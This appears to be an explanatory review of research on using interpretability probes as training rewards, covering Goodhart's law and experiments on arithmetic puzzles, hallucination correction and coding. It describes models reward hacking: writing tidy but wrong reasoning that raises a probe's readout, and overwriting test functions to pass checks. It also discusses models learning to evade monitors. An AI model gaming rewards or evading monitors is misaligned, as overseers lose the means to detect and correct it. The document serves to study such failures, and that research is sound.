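The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal. When a reward is computed from a probe, the proxy is the probe's readout and the goal is the concept the probe is meant to detect.

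*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Choosing among the 16 answers is an example, and the difference there is association. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post by Garrabrant that introduced these categories, calls this kind the most benign and the hardest to avoid. The answer with the highest readout is still the best choice in expectation, even though its readout overstates how good it is. In the calculation above, adding candidates always raises the expected value of the concept.

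*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The calculation above excludes this by assuming normal distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the harm is weak when the error in a proxy is normally distributed, but that when the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the proxy.

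A simpler case shows how the gain can disappear. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an odd phrase, unrelated to the concept, that raises the readout far more than anything else could. Such an answer turns up 1.6% of the time with 16 candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000. Whenever it does, the developer picks it regardless of the concept, so selecting from more candidates makes the result worse. Policy-gradient training is more exposed to this problem than a choice among 16, because rewarding the phrase makes the model more likely to write it again. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing options with high but not extreme scores. Prasad and colleagues instead limit the problem by multiplying the probe's score by scores for legibility and relevance, so garbled text gets a low reward even if its readout is high.

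*Causal Goodhart* occurs when an intervention raises the proxy by a path that doesn't raise the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the most direct form metric manipulation, and give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades. The same thing happens when a gradient through the probe's readout moves activations along a direction the network doesn't use, so the readout rises but the statement remains false.

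*Goodhart Taxonomy* adds that causal Goodhart goes away if one only samples cases with a high proxy value and doesn't intervene. Choosing among outputs seems to be this kind of sampling, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that appears to contradict the claim. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length. Selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

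The disagreement is about which correlations still hold among the candidates. If long candidates are still more informative on average, choosing a long one helps. In Case B, truth and association have a correlation of 0.24 in the probe's data. If the correlation were the same among the 16 candidates, choosing by the mean difference would raise the concept by 0.40 instead of 0.21. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that when a shared cause produces the correlation between proxy and goal, the two are uncorrelated wherever that cause is fixed. A correlation that comes from differences between topics would therefore vanish among the candidates, since they all answer the same question. A developer would have to measure the covariance among answers to the same question to find out what a probe reward will select for.

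In *adversarial Goodhart*, another agent with its own goal exploits the proxy. A model that deliberately wrote text to fool a probe would be an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* argues that the models of 2022 were unlikely to do this because they were too weak for such strategies.

### The case for rewarding readouts

Prasad and colleagues' first argument for using probes as a reward is cost. Checking a factual claim takes a capable model with web search, and they estimate that using one as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. Their probes, trained to imitate that checker, did the scoring for about $3,800. They also argue that a model's activations can track a concept that the model can't report accurately when asked.

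They expect simple probes to be harder to exploit than a large reward model. A large model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which go wrong on new inputs, while a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to fit the data. The probe can still settle on a wrong one. In case B, even the best linear probe rewards association.

The premise that Prasad and colleagues state most openly is that the probe is calibrated, meaning that claims with a readout of 90% should be true about 90% of the time. A probe is calibrated on a particular set of texts, so it can be calibrated before training but not afterwards. In the invented network, truth and *p* agree in 90 out of 100 statements. Suppose a probe reads only *p* and gives 90% for probable statements and 10% for improbable ones. If the 10 disagreements are split evenly between probable and improbable statements, this probe is perfectly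 calibrated. If training then makes every statement probable without affecting truth, the probe gives 90% for all of them, but half are still false. The argument therefore depends on the probe being calibrated on the texts that training produces.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* gives a different reason, which is that judging only outputs can reward good behaviour that comes from a bad internal process, and a probe might detect the difference. The essay also argues that a model should be slow to learn to evade the probe under policy-gradient training. Suppose a model cheats in 16 of 32 attempts, and an accurate probe flags the cheating. Nearly all the unflagged attempts are honest, so training mostly reinforces honesty. If honesty accounts for 99% of the variation in the reward and probe failure for 1%, and both are equally easy to learn, honesty should increase much faster.

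The covariance rule applies here too, and it requires the concept to account for most of the reward's variation among the attempts. A good held-out score doesn't establish this, because a probe could score perfectly while relying on both the concept and a correlate if the two always matched in the probe's data. The correlate could then vary independently of the concept during training on the reward.

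Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, makes a more cautious case in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Activations may also make some goals easier to specify, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model knowing it is being watched. He expects gradient descent to find whichever is easier, learning the desired behaviour or fooling the probe, so the probe needs to be harder to fool than the behaviour is to learn. The probe doesn't have to be impossible to fool, but it must be harder to fool on tasks where honest work is very hard and cheating is easy.

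### The case against

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) trains against probes but also states the basic objection to doing so. A monitor may become unreliable once it is a training target, because the model can learn to continue the monitored behaviour in ways the probe doesn't detect. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it more strongly in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", because developers need those tools to discover when a model misbehaves.

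A small example shows how this objection and the argument about slow evasion can both be right. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 50 are honest, 49 are cheating that the probe flags, and one is cheating that it misses. Training eliminates the flagged attempts and scales up the rest equally. Cheating falls from 50% of attempts to about 2%, which is a large improvement, but the share of cheating that the probe flags falls from 98% to zero.

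The calculation assumes that honest attempts and cheating that the probe misses get the same reward. If cheating also passes tests that honest work fails, missed cheating grows faster than honest work. With a 20% advantage in each round of training, it would become as common as honest work after about 22 rounds, even from a starting ratio of one to 50. The argument about slow evasion therefore applies mainly to the start of training, when missed cheating is rare.

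The objection depends on the premise that evasive behaviour already occurs or that training can reach it step by step. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AI and the brain, examines this premise in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but argues that human brains use a similar kind of reward and avoid the most obvious form of this failure, though they may still fail in other ways. In his account, a person's beliefs about a friend's suffering can trigger an innate reward, but that reward updates only the person's desires, while prediction errors update the beliefs. The reward therefore creates no gradient toward hiding the beliefs from the system that reads them.

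Byrnes later added that even this arrangement can still reinforce deception. If a plan to deceive without setting off the alarm arises by chance, the reward will make it more common, and a plan that partly evades the alarm can be a step towards one that fully does. Policy-gradient training with a frozen copy has the same problem. It reinforces any text that happens to fool the copy, even though no gradient points towards fooling it.

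The most serious disagreement is over what developers lose if the probe stops working. Commenters on Nanda's post argue that developers need a detector that was never used to train the model. If training against bad outputs hides the bad behaviour, developers can still check the model's written reasoning, and then its activations. If they train against the activations too, they may have nothing left to check. Nanda replies that interpretability includes many techniques, so when linear probes for one concept fail, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. He is more worried about refitting the probe every 100 steps or so, because that could train a model whose representations no probe can read.

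Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, concedes that passing gradients through a probe in the simplest way makes the probe useless. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) similarly recommends deciding which proxies to train on and which to keep for evaluation.

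This proposal works only if the two sets of tools fail for different reasons. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using a second proxy to check the result of optimising the first, provided that their errors are independent. Two probes fitted to the same statements don't have independent errors, even if only one is linear. In case B, both would learn to rely on association, and both readouts would rise as the model produced more of it. A probe fitted to statements in which association and truth disagree would be a better check.

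## What happened when probe readouts were used as rewards?

Few experiments have used a probe's readouts to reward a language model, and their results range from collapse to clear improvement. The most detailed account of a collapse is *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course report that was not peer reviewed and reports no repeated training runs. However, it tests the same probe in reading, steering and training, on a task where a program can check every answer.

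### A correctness probe on arithmetic puzzles

In the Countdown task, the model gets three or four small numbers and has to write an equation that uses each number exactly once and equals a given target. A program gives a correct answer 1 point, a wrong but readable equation 0.1 and anything else 0. Yeung and Ramaswamy used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They started from a version already trained on example solutions and trained it for 100 steps with the program's score as the reward.

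They then fitted a logistic probe to the activation at the end of the model's reasoning, just before it writes an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC on 406 new problems was 0.98. When they sampled 16 attempts at each problem and kept the one with the highest readout, accuracy rose 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. In a model three times as large, it rose 8.6 points.

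Steering along the probe's direction did no better than steering equally far along a random one. At three strengths, accuracy was 7 points lower, 2 points higher and 3 points lower than with random steering. Each comparison used only 97 partial solutions, so these differences have a standard error of about 7 points, and the test could have missed a moderate effect. As with Liu's medical questions, a fixed push also can't supply the right answer, which differs from puzzle to puzzle. The null result is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the probe reads.

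### The probe as the whole reward

Next, Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the reward. The program still scored each attempt, but its score no longer affected training. One run started from the model they had already trained on the program's score, and the other started from the same model before that training.

| Training step | Readout, later start | Program's score, later start | Readout, earlier start | Program's score, earlier start |
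|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The probe's training data came from the model used for the later start. In that run, the readout and the program's score stayed close for about 30 steps before separating, while in the other run they separated almost immediately. Fitting a probe to the model's own outputs may therefore delay the failure, but didn't prevent it here.

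The losses of 25 and 22 points in Yeung and Ramaswamy's summary measure different things. The 25 points are the fall in the program's score during training in one run. The 22 points are the fall in first-answer accuracy on held-out problems in the other run, from 29.0% to 7.3%. In the first run, that accuracy fell by 31 points, from 55.0% to 23.6%. The program's score fell less than accuracy partly because the program gives 0.1 for a wrong equation.

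### What the model wrote instead

To find out what had raised the readout, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven features of style in the model's reasoning:

- the phrase "let me"
- the phrase "step by step"
- the word "therefore"
- the phrase "the answer is"
- language of checking, such as "verified", "this works" or "perfect"
- numbered steps
- words that mark a sequence, such as "first" and "next"

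In the model trained on the program's score, the average attempt had 2.0 of these features, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the probe-reward run with the earlier start, the average was 4.3 and the correlation was 0.03. Every attempt had at least three of the features, compared with 15% before. The model still wrote tidy reasoning, but the arithmetic was wrong. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

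A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.7, so the probe must have read much more than this list of features. But training doesn't raise everything the probe reads by the same amount. A small model can learn to write "step by step" in every attempt much more easily than to solve every puzzle. As in the earlier calculation with 16 answers, a correlate that accounts for a modest part of the readout can rise more than the concept.

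The evidence that style caused the high readouts is indirect. The comparison uses a different model from the one the run started with, so some of the difference in style may have existed before the run. A direct test would add these phrases to wrong solutions and measure the readout.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also say that in the run with the later start, the model learned a different trick, writing many answers in each attempt. But the probe reads the activation before the first answer, and later text can't change that activation, so the extra answers can't have earned the reward. They are probably a side effect.

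The readout may also have risen for reasons unrelated to the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy computed the reward from a copy of the model that they replaced with the latest version each round, so the same text might have received a higher readout in later rounds. Scoring the final texts with the original model would show how much of the rise came from changes in the text.

### Did the direction become causal?

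The report's most striking claim is that training on the probe's readout turned its direction into one that controls the model's accuracy. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the steering test on the model from the later start, after its training on the probe. They also tested a second direction that predicts correctness but had played no part in the reward. These are the accuracies at the strength they emphasise:

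| Direction | No push | Push along the direction | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewarded probe's direction | 23.7% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| The unrewarded direction | 27.8% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

The claimed effect is the 8.3-point gap between 25.3% and 17.0%. The paper doesn't give the sample size beside the results, but the percentages match counts out of 194. With that sample size, the gap's standard error is about 4 points, or more if the 194 include repeated attempts from the same partial solutions. The gap is therefore about two standard errors. It is also the largest of three, as the differences at the other two strengths were +4.1 and −5.2 points.

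Most of the gap comes from the random push, which lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. Pushing along the probe's direction raised it by 1.6 points, or three answers out of 194. In the test of the unrewarded direction, a random push of the same strength left accuracy at 25.8%, and the probe's direction has no advantage over that result. The 6-point change from the original test is also smaller than its standard error of about 8 points. These results don't show that training made the direction causal.

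### Giving the probe less influence

Yeung and Ramaswamy also describe three designs in which the program's score stays in the reward. The simplest to analyse uses the probe as a *baseline*, a number that the training method subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. Their method normally compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. The new version subtracts the average readout of the other attempts instead:

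credit for attempt *i* = program's score for *i* − average readout of the other attempts.

The subtracted number doesn't depend on attempt *i*, so on average it doesn't change what training favours, and the model can't gain credit by raising its own readout. This argument is sound, but Yeung and Ramaswamy never tested the design. A bad probe could still slow training. If readouts were near 0.99 and the program's scores near 0.3, most attempts would look like failures and the updates would be noisier.

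The second design multiplies the program's score by the probe's readout. A wrong answer can then earn at most 0.1, however high its readout. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% after training on the program's score alone. This gain isn't statistically significant in an analysis with one attempt per problem (p ≈ 0.18). Correlates can still earn reward in this design, because a correct answer earns more with a readout of 0.9 than with a readout of 0.5.

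In the third design, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. Training uses only the four with the highest readouts and rewards them with the program's score. Accuracy was 59.8%, again within the noise. The average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as the model learning to commit early. An average below one also means that at least 9% of attempts contained no answer.

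Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer when the model has less "gradient access" to it. This wording is misleading because they used policy-gradient training, so no gradient passed through the probe in any run. The designs differ in how much reward the model can get by raising the readout. Yeung and Ramaswamy recommend the safer designs especially for tasks where no program can check the answer, but all three designs need a program that can.

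### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Goodfire's experiment went much better. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to deal with its own hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported factual claims. They report 58% fewer hallucinations, but only when a set of probes keeps running alongside the model after training.

One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is a hallucination. When that estimate is high enough, the model gets a chance to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the response during training. The reduction has three parts:

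| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims, with no probes running | 10% |
| The model makes fewer false claims after seeing corrections inserted earlier in its answer | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13% |

The untrained model also improves when it runs with the detection probes and inserts its own corrections. Its reduction is about 31%, so training accounts for roughly 27 of the 58 points. A small part of that gain comes from sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the reward probes to choose among them.

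The 10% improvement for the model alone is more encouraging than it looks because it was a side effect of training, which rewarded the responses to flagged claims rather than the original answers. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Its scores on most standard benchmarks changed by about a point or less, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two points.

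The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which had also labelled the probes' training data. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes could learn to reward it and the evaluation would miss it. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but a different grader would be a more independent test. The Countdown experiment didn't have this problem because the program that checks its equations doesn't mark wrong ones as correct.

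### Did the reward probes stay accurate?

As Prasad and colleagues trained the model using the frozen copy's probe readouts as rewards, Gemini rated more of the model's corrections and retractions as successful. Most of the gain came in the first 300 of 360 steps. In Countdown, by contrast, the independent score fell as the readout rose.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The probes picked the best of 32 responses equally well from the trained model's activations and from the original model's. Prasad and colleagues take this as evidence that training changed the model's behaviour more easily than its representations. But the reward was computed from a frozen copy's activations, so changing the trained model's representations alone couldn't have raised it. The result comes from a single training run and is weak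 evidence of what would happen without the frozen copy.

The detection probes were not used as rewards in training. In the trained model's ordinary answers, 88% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 61% of all hallucinations, so they are useful but miss many. The same measurements on the original model would show whether training had made the probes worse.

In a separate test, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among up to 256 responses from the untrained model. The success rate kept rising with the number of responses, so the highest readouts hadn't become misleading in this range. With 256 responses, choosing by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 points higher than choosing by Gemma's own ratings.

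Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe scores by scores for legibility and relevance, and also pushed the model towards a fixed ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so without the fixed ratio the model might have earned most of its reward by retracting everything.

### Penalising cheating on code

A probe can also lower the reward when it detects unwanted behaviour. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman penalised a reward model's score using a probe for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Newer experiments penalise *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task.

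In one coding benchmark, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code overwrite the function that runs the tests. Without any countermeasure, the trained model cheated on about 79% of the test problems. The researchers fitted a logistic probe to activations on cheating and honest solutions, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.99. When the probe flagged a solution, they reduced its reward by the amount given for a correct solution. With this penalty, none of three training runs learned to cheat. When they instead left flagged solutions out of training, one run in three learned to cheat.

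The probe classified only about 80% of solutions correctly during training. A more accurate monitor did worse. It used the true labels with 10% of them flipped at random, and one run in three learned to cheat. The kind of error may explain this. In the benchmark, any solution that passes the tests earns 3.5, while an honest failure usually earns 0.5. If a monitor catches a share *q* of the cheating and subtracts a penalty *P*, cheating earns on average

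3.5 − *qP*.

Cheating is worse than an honest failure only if *P* is greater than 3/*q*. With *q* = 0.9 and *P* = 3, cheating still earns 0.8, so training favours it. A monitor that catches almost all cheating but raises many false alarms can therefore protect better than a more accurate one that misses a tenth of the cheating.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that its logistic probes depended heavily on response length and stopped catching cheating as responses grew longer during training. Dilution may be part of the reason for probes that average over all tokens. If 50 tokens in a 500-token response carry the evidence, doubling the response's length halves their share of the average. The paper switched to probes that learn how much weight to give each token, the same general type that Prasad and colleagues used. More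 generally, models can learn to evade a monitor if they are trained against it strongly enough.

### A mean difference as a penalty

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used a mean-difference direction instead of a logistic probe. They wrote pairs of sentences about taking illegitimate shortcuts, none of them about code. In one pair, one sentence describes someone who improves a score by closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes someone who fixes it. The direction is the average difference in activation between the two sentences across 60 pairs. It separated cheating from other solutions with an AUROC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style performed close to chance.

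Their penalty compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's readout exceeds their average. If *z* is positive, the reward becomes

reward × (1 − α / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)).

At their chosen strength, α = 2, what they call a discount reverses the reward for above-average readouts. The multiplier is zero at the average and −0.46 at one standard deviation above it. With α = 1 it never falls below zero, so cheating still earns some reward. This probably explains why α = 2 worked so much better for Phi-4-mini, which cheated 24.9% of the time with that setting and 84.0% with α = 1.

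| Model | Cheating, no penalty | Cheating, language model as judge | Cheating, penalty from the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | not tested | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | not tested | 16.0% |

The models also solved more problems without exploiting the loophole. Phi-4-mini's share of correct solutions rose from 1.2% to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% when it trained with no loophole available.

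Because the penalty is relative, it can't stop cheating once every attempt at a problem involves cheating. The attempts with below-average readouts then keep their full reward, so training favours cheating that the direction detects less well. This may account for some of the cheating that remained.

Wu and Tang say they read the activation at the last token of the prompt, but they presumably read it at a token in the response. The activation at the last prompt token is the same for every attempt at a problem, so *z* would always be zero and the penalty would do nothing.

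### Do concept directions survive training?

A fixed probe is useful during training only if the model keeps representing the concept in the same way. Wu and Tang checked this by recomputing their directions from the same sentences after training. The new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals, whether or not the model had learned to cheat.

This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning needn't disturb a concept direction. However, Wu and Tang measured models trained without the penalty, so changing the direction would not have increased their reward. They also used the same sentences each time, none of them about code, so the model's representation of its own cheating could have changed without changing the cosine. A shift that affects both sentences in a pair equally would also cancel out of the difference, though it would still change a readout with a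 fixed threshold. A better test would repeat the measurement after training with the penalty, on both the sentences and the model's own code.

### Choosing a robot's movements

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested an internal reward on Octo, a robot controller, in simulation. The reward came from sparse autoencoder features, some of which had been associated with success in a small pilot. The researchers generated several candidate movements at each stage and chose those with the highest reward, without training the controller.

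Choosing movements this way raised the internal reward well above what random choices achieved, but the robot succeeded in only one of four trials, while the unmodified controller succeeded in all four. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance. Choosing movements at random also succeeded once, so there is no sign that the features helped or harmed. Switching to the researchers' own way of generating movements had by itself reduced the successes to three.

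### Which features go with success?

| Experiment | What the readout does | What else affects the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, probe alone | Is the reward | A very weak penalty for drifting from a reference model | Accuracy fell by 22 to 31 points |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, product | Multiplies the reward | A program that checks the answer | Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, within the noise |
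| Prasad and colleagues | Multiplies the reward | Legibility, relevance, ratio of corrections to retractions | 10% fewer hallucinations, or 58% with the probes running |
| Coding benchmark | Subtracts from the reward | Tests of the code | No run learned to cheat |
| Wu and Tang | Reduces or reverses the reward | Tests of the code | Cheating fell to between 15% and 25% |

In the experiments that went well, the model couldn't earn a high reward from the readout alone, because it also had to pass tests or write relevant, legible text. The language model that collapsed was the only one whose reward came almost entirely from a readout.

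The Countdown probe failed as a reward despite an AUROC of 0.98, while Prasad and colleagues' reward probes scored about 0.88. The scores come from different tasks, but they suggest that a probe's AUROC before training is a poor guide to whether it will work as a reward.

The behaviour that the probe targets may also matter. Overwriting a test function is visible in the code, and a simple text search might catch it. In one small arithmetic experiment, a probe detected cheating with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the model's answer with a number in the prompt detected every case. Success at penalising such obvious behaviour is weak evidence that probes can be used to reward honesty, for which no simple check exists.

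Prasad and colleagues used a model 24 times as large as the Countdown model, a frozen copy, a different kind of probe and extra terms in the reward, and any of these could explain their success. Training the Countdown model again with a frozen copy would test one of them cheaply, since the whole student project cost about $265 in computing. Training Gemma on the probe scores without the other reward terms would test another.

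None of these studies compares a logistic probe with a mean difference as a reward. The coding benchmark paper tested both as classifiers and chose the logistic probe before training began. The closest comparison is with Wu and Tang's experiment, which also trained Qwen3-4B on similar problems with the same kind of loophole. The cheating rate after training was 0% with the logistic probe and 18.1% with the mean difference. But the logistic probe was trained on real examples of cheating in code, the mean difference was computed from general sentences, and the penalties had different formulas. The earlier worked examples suggested that the covariance-adjusted direction should often give a correlate less reward than the mean difference does, but no experiment here tests that.

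The studies also don't show whether a better-chosen direction would help. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest rewriting correct and incorrect solutions in the same neutral style before fitting the probe, which would balance the correlates they found, but they didn't try it. None of the studies selected a direction by intervention, for example with DAS, and then used its readout as a reward.
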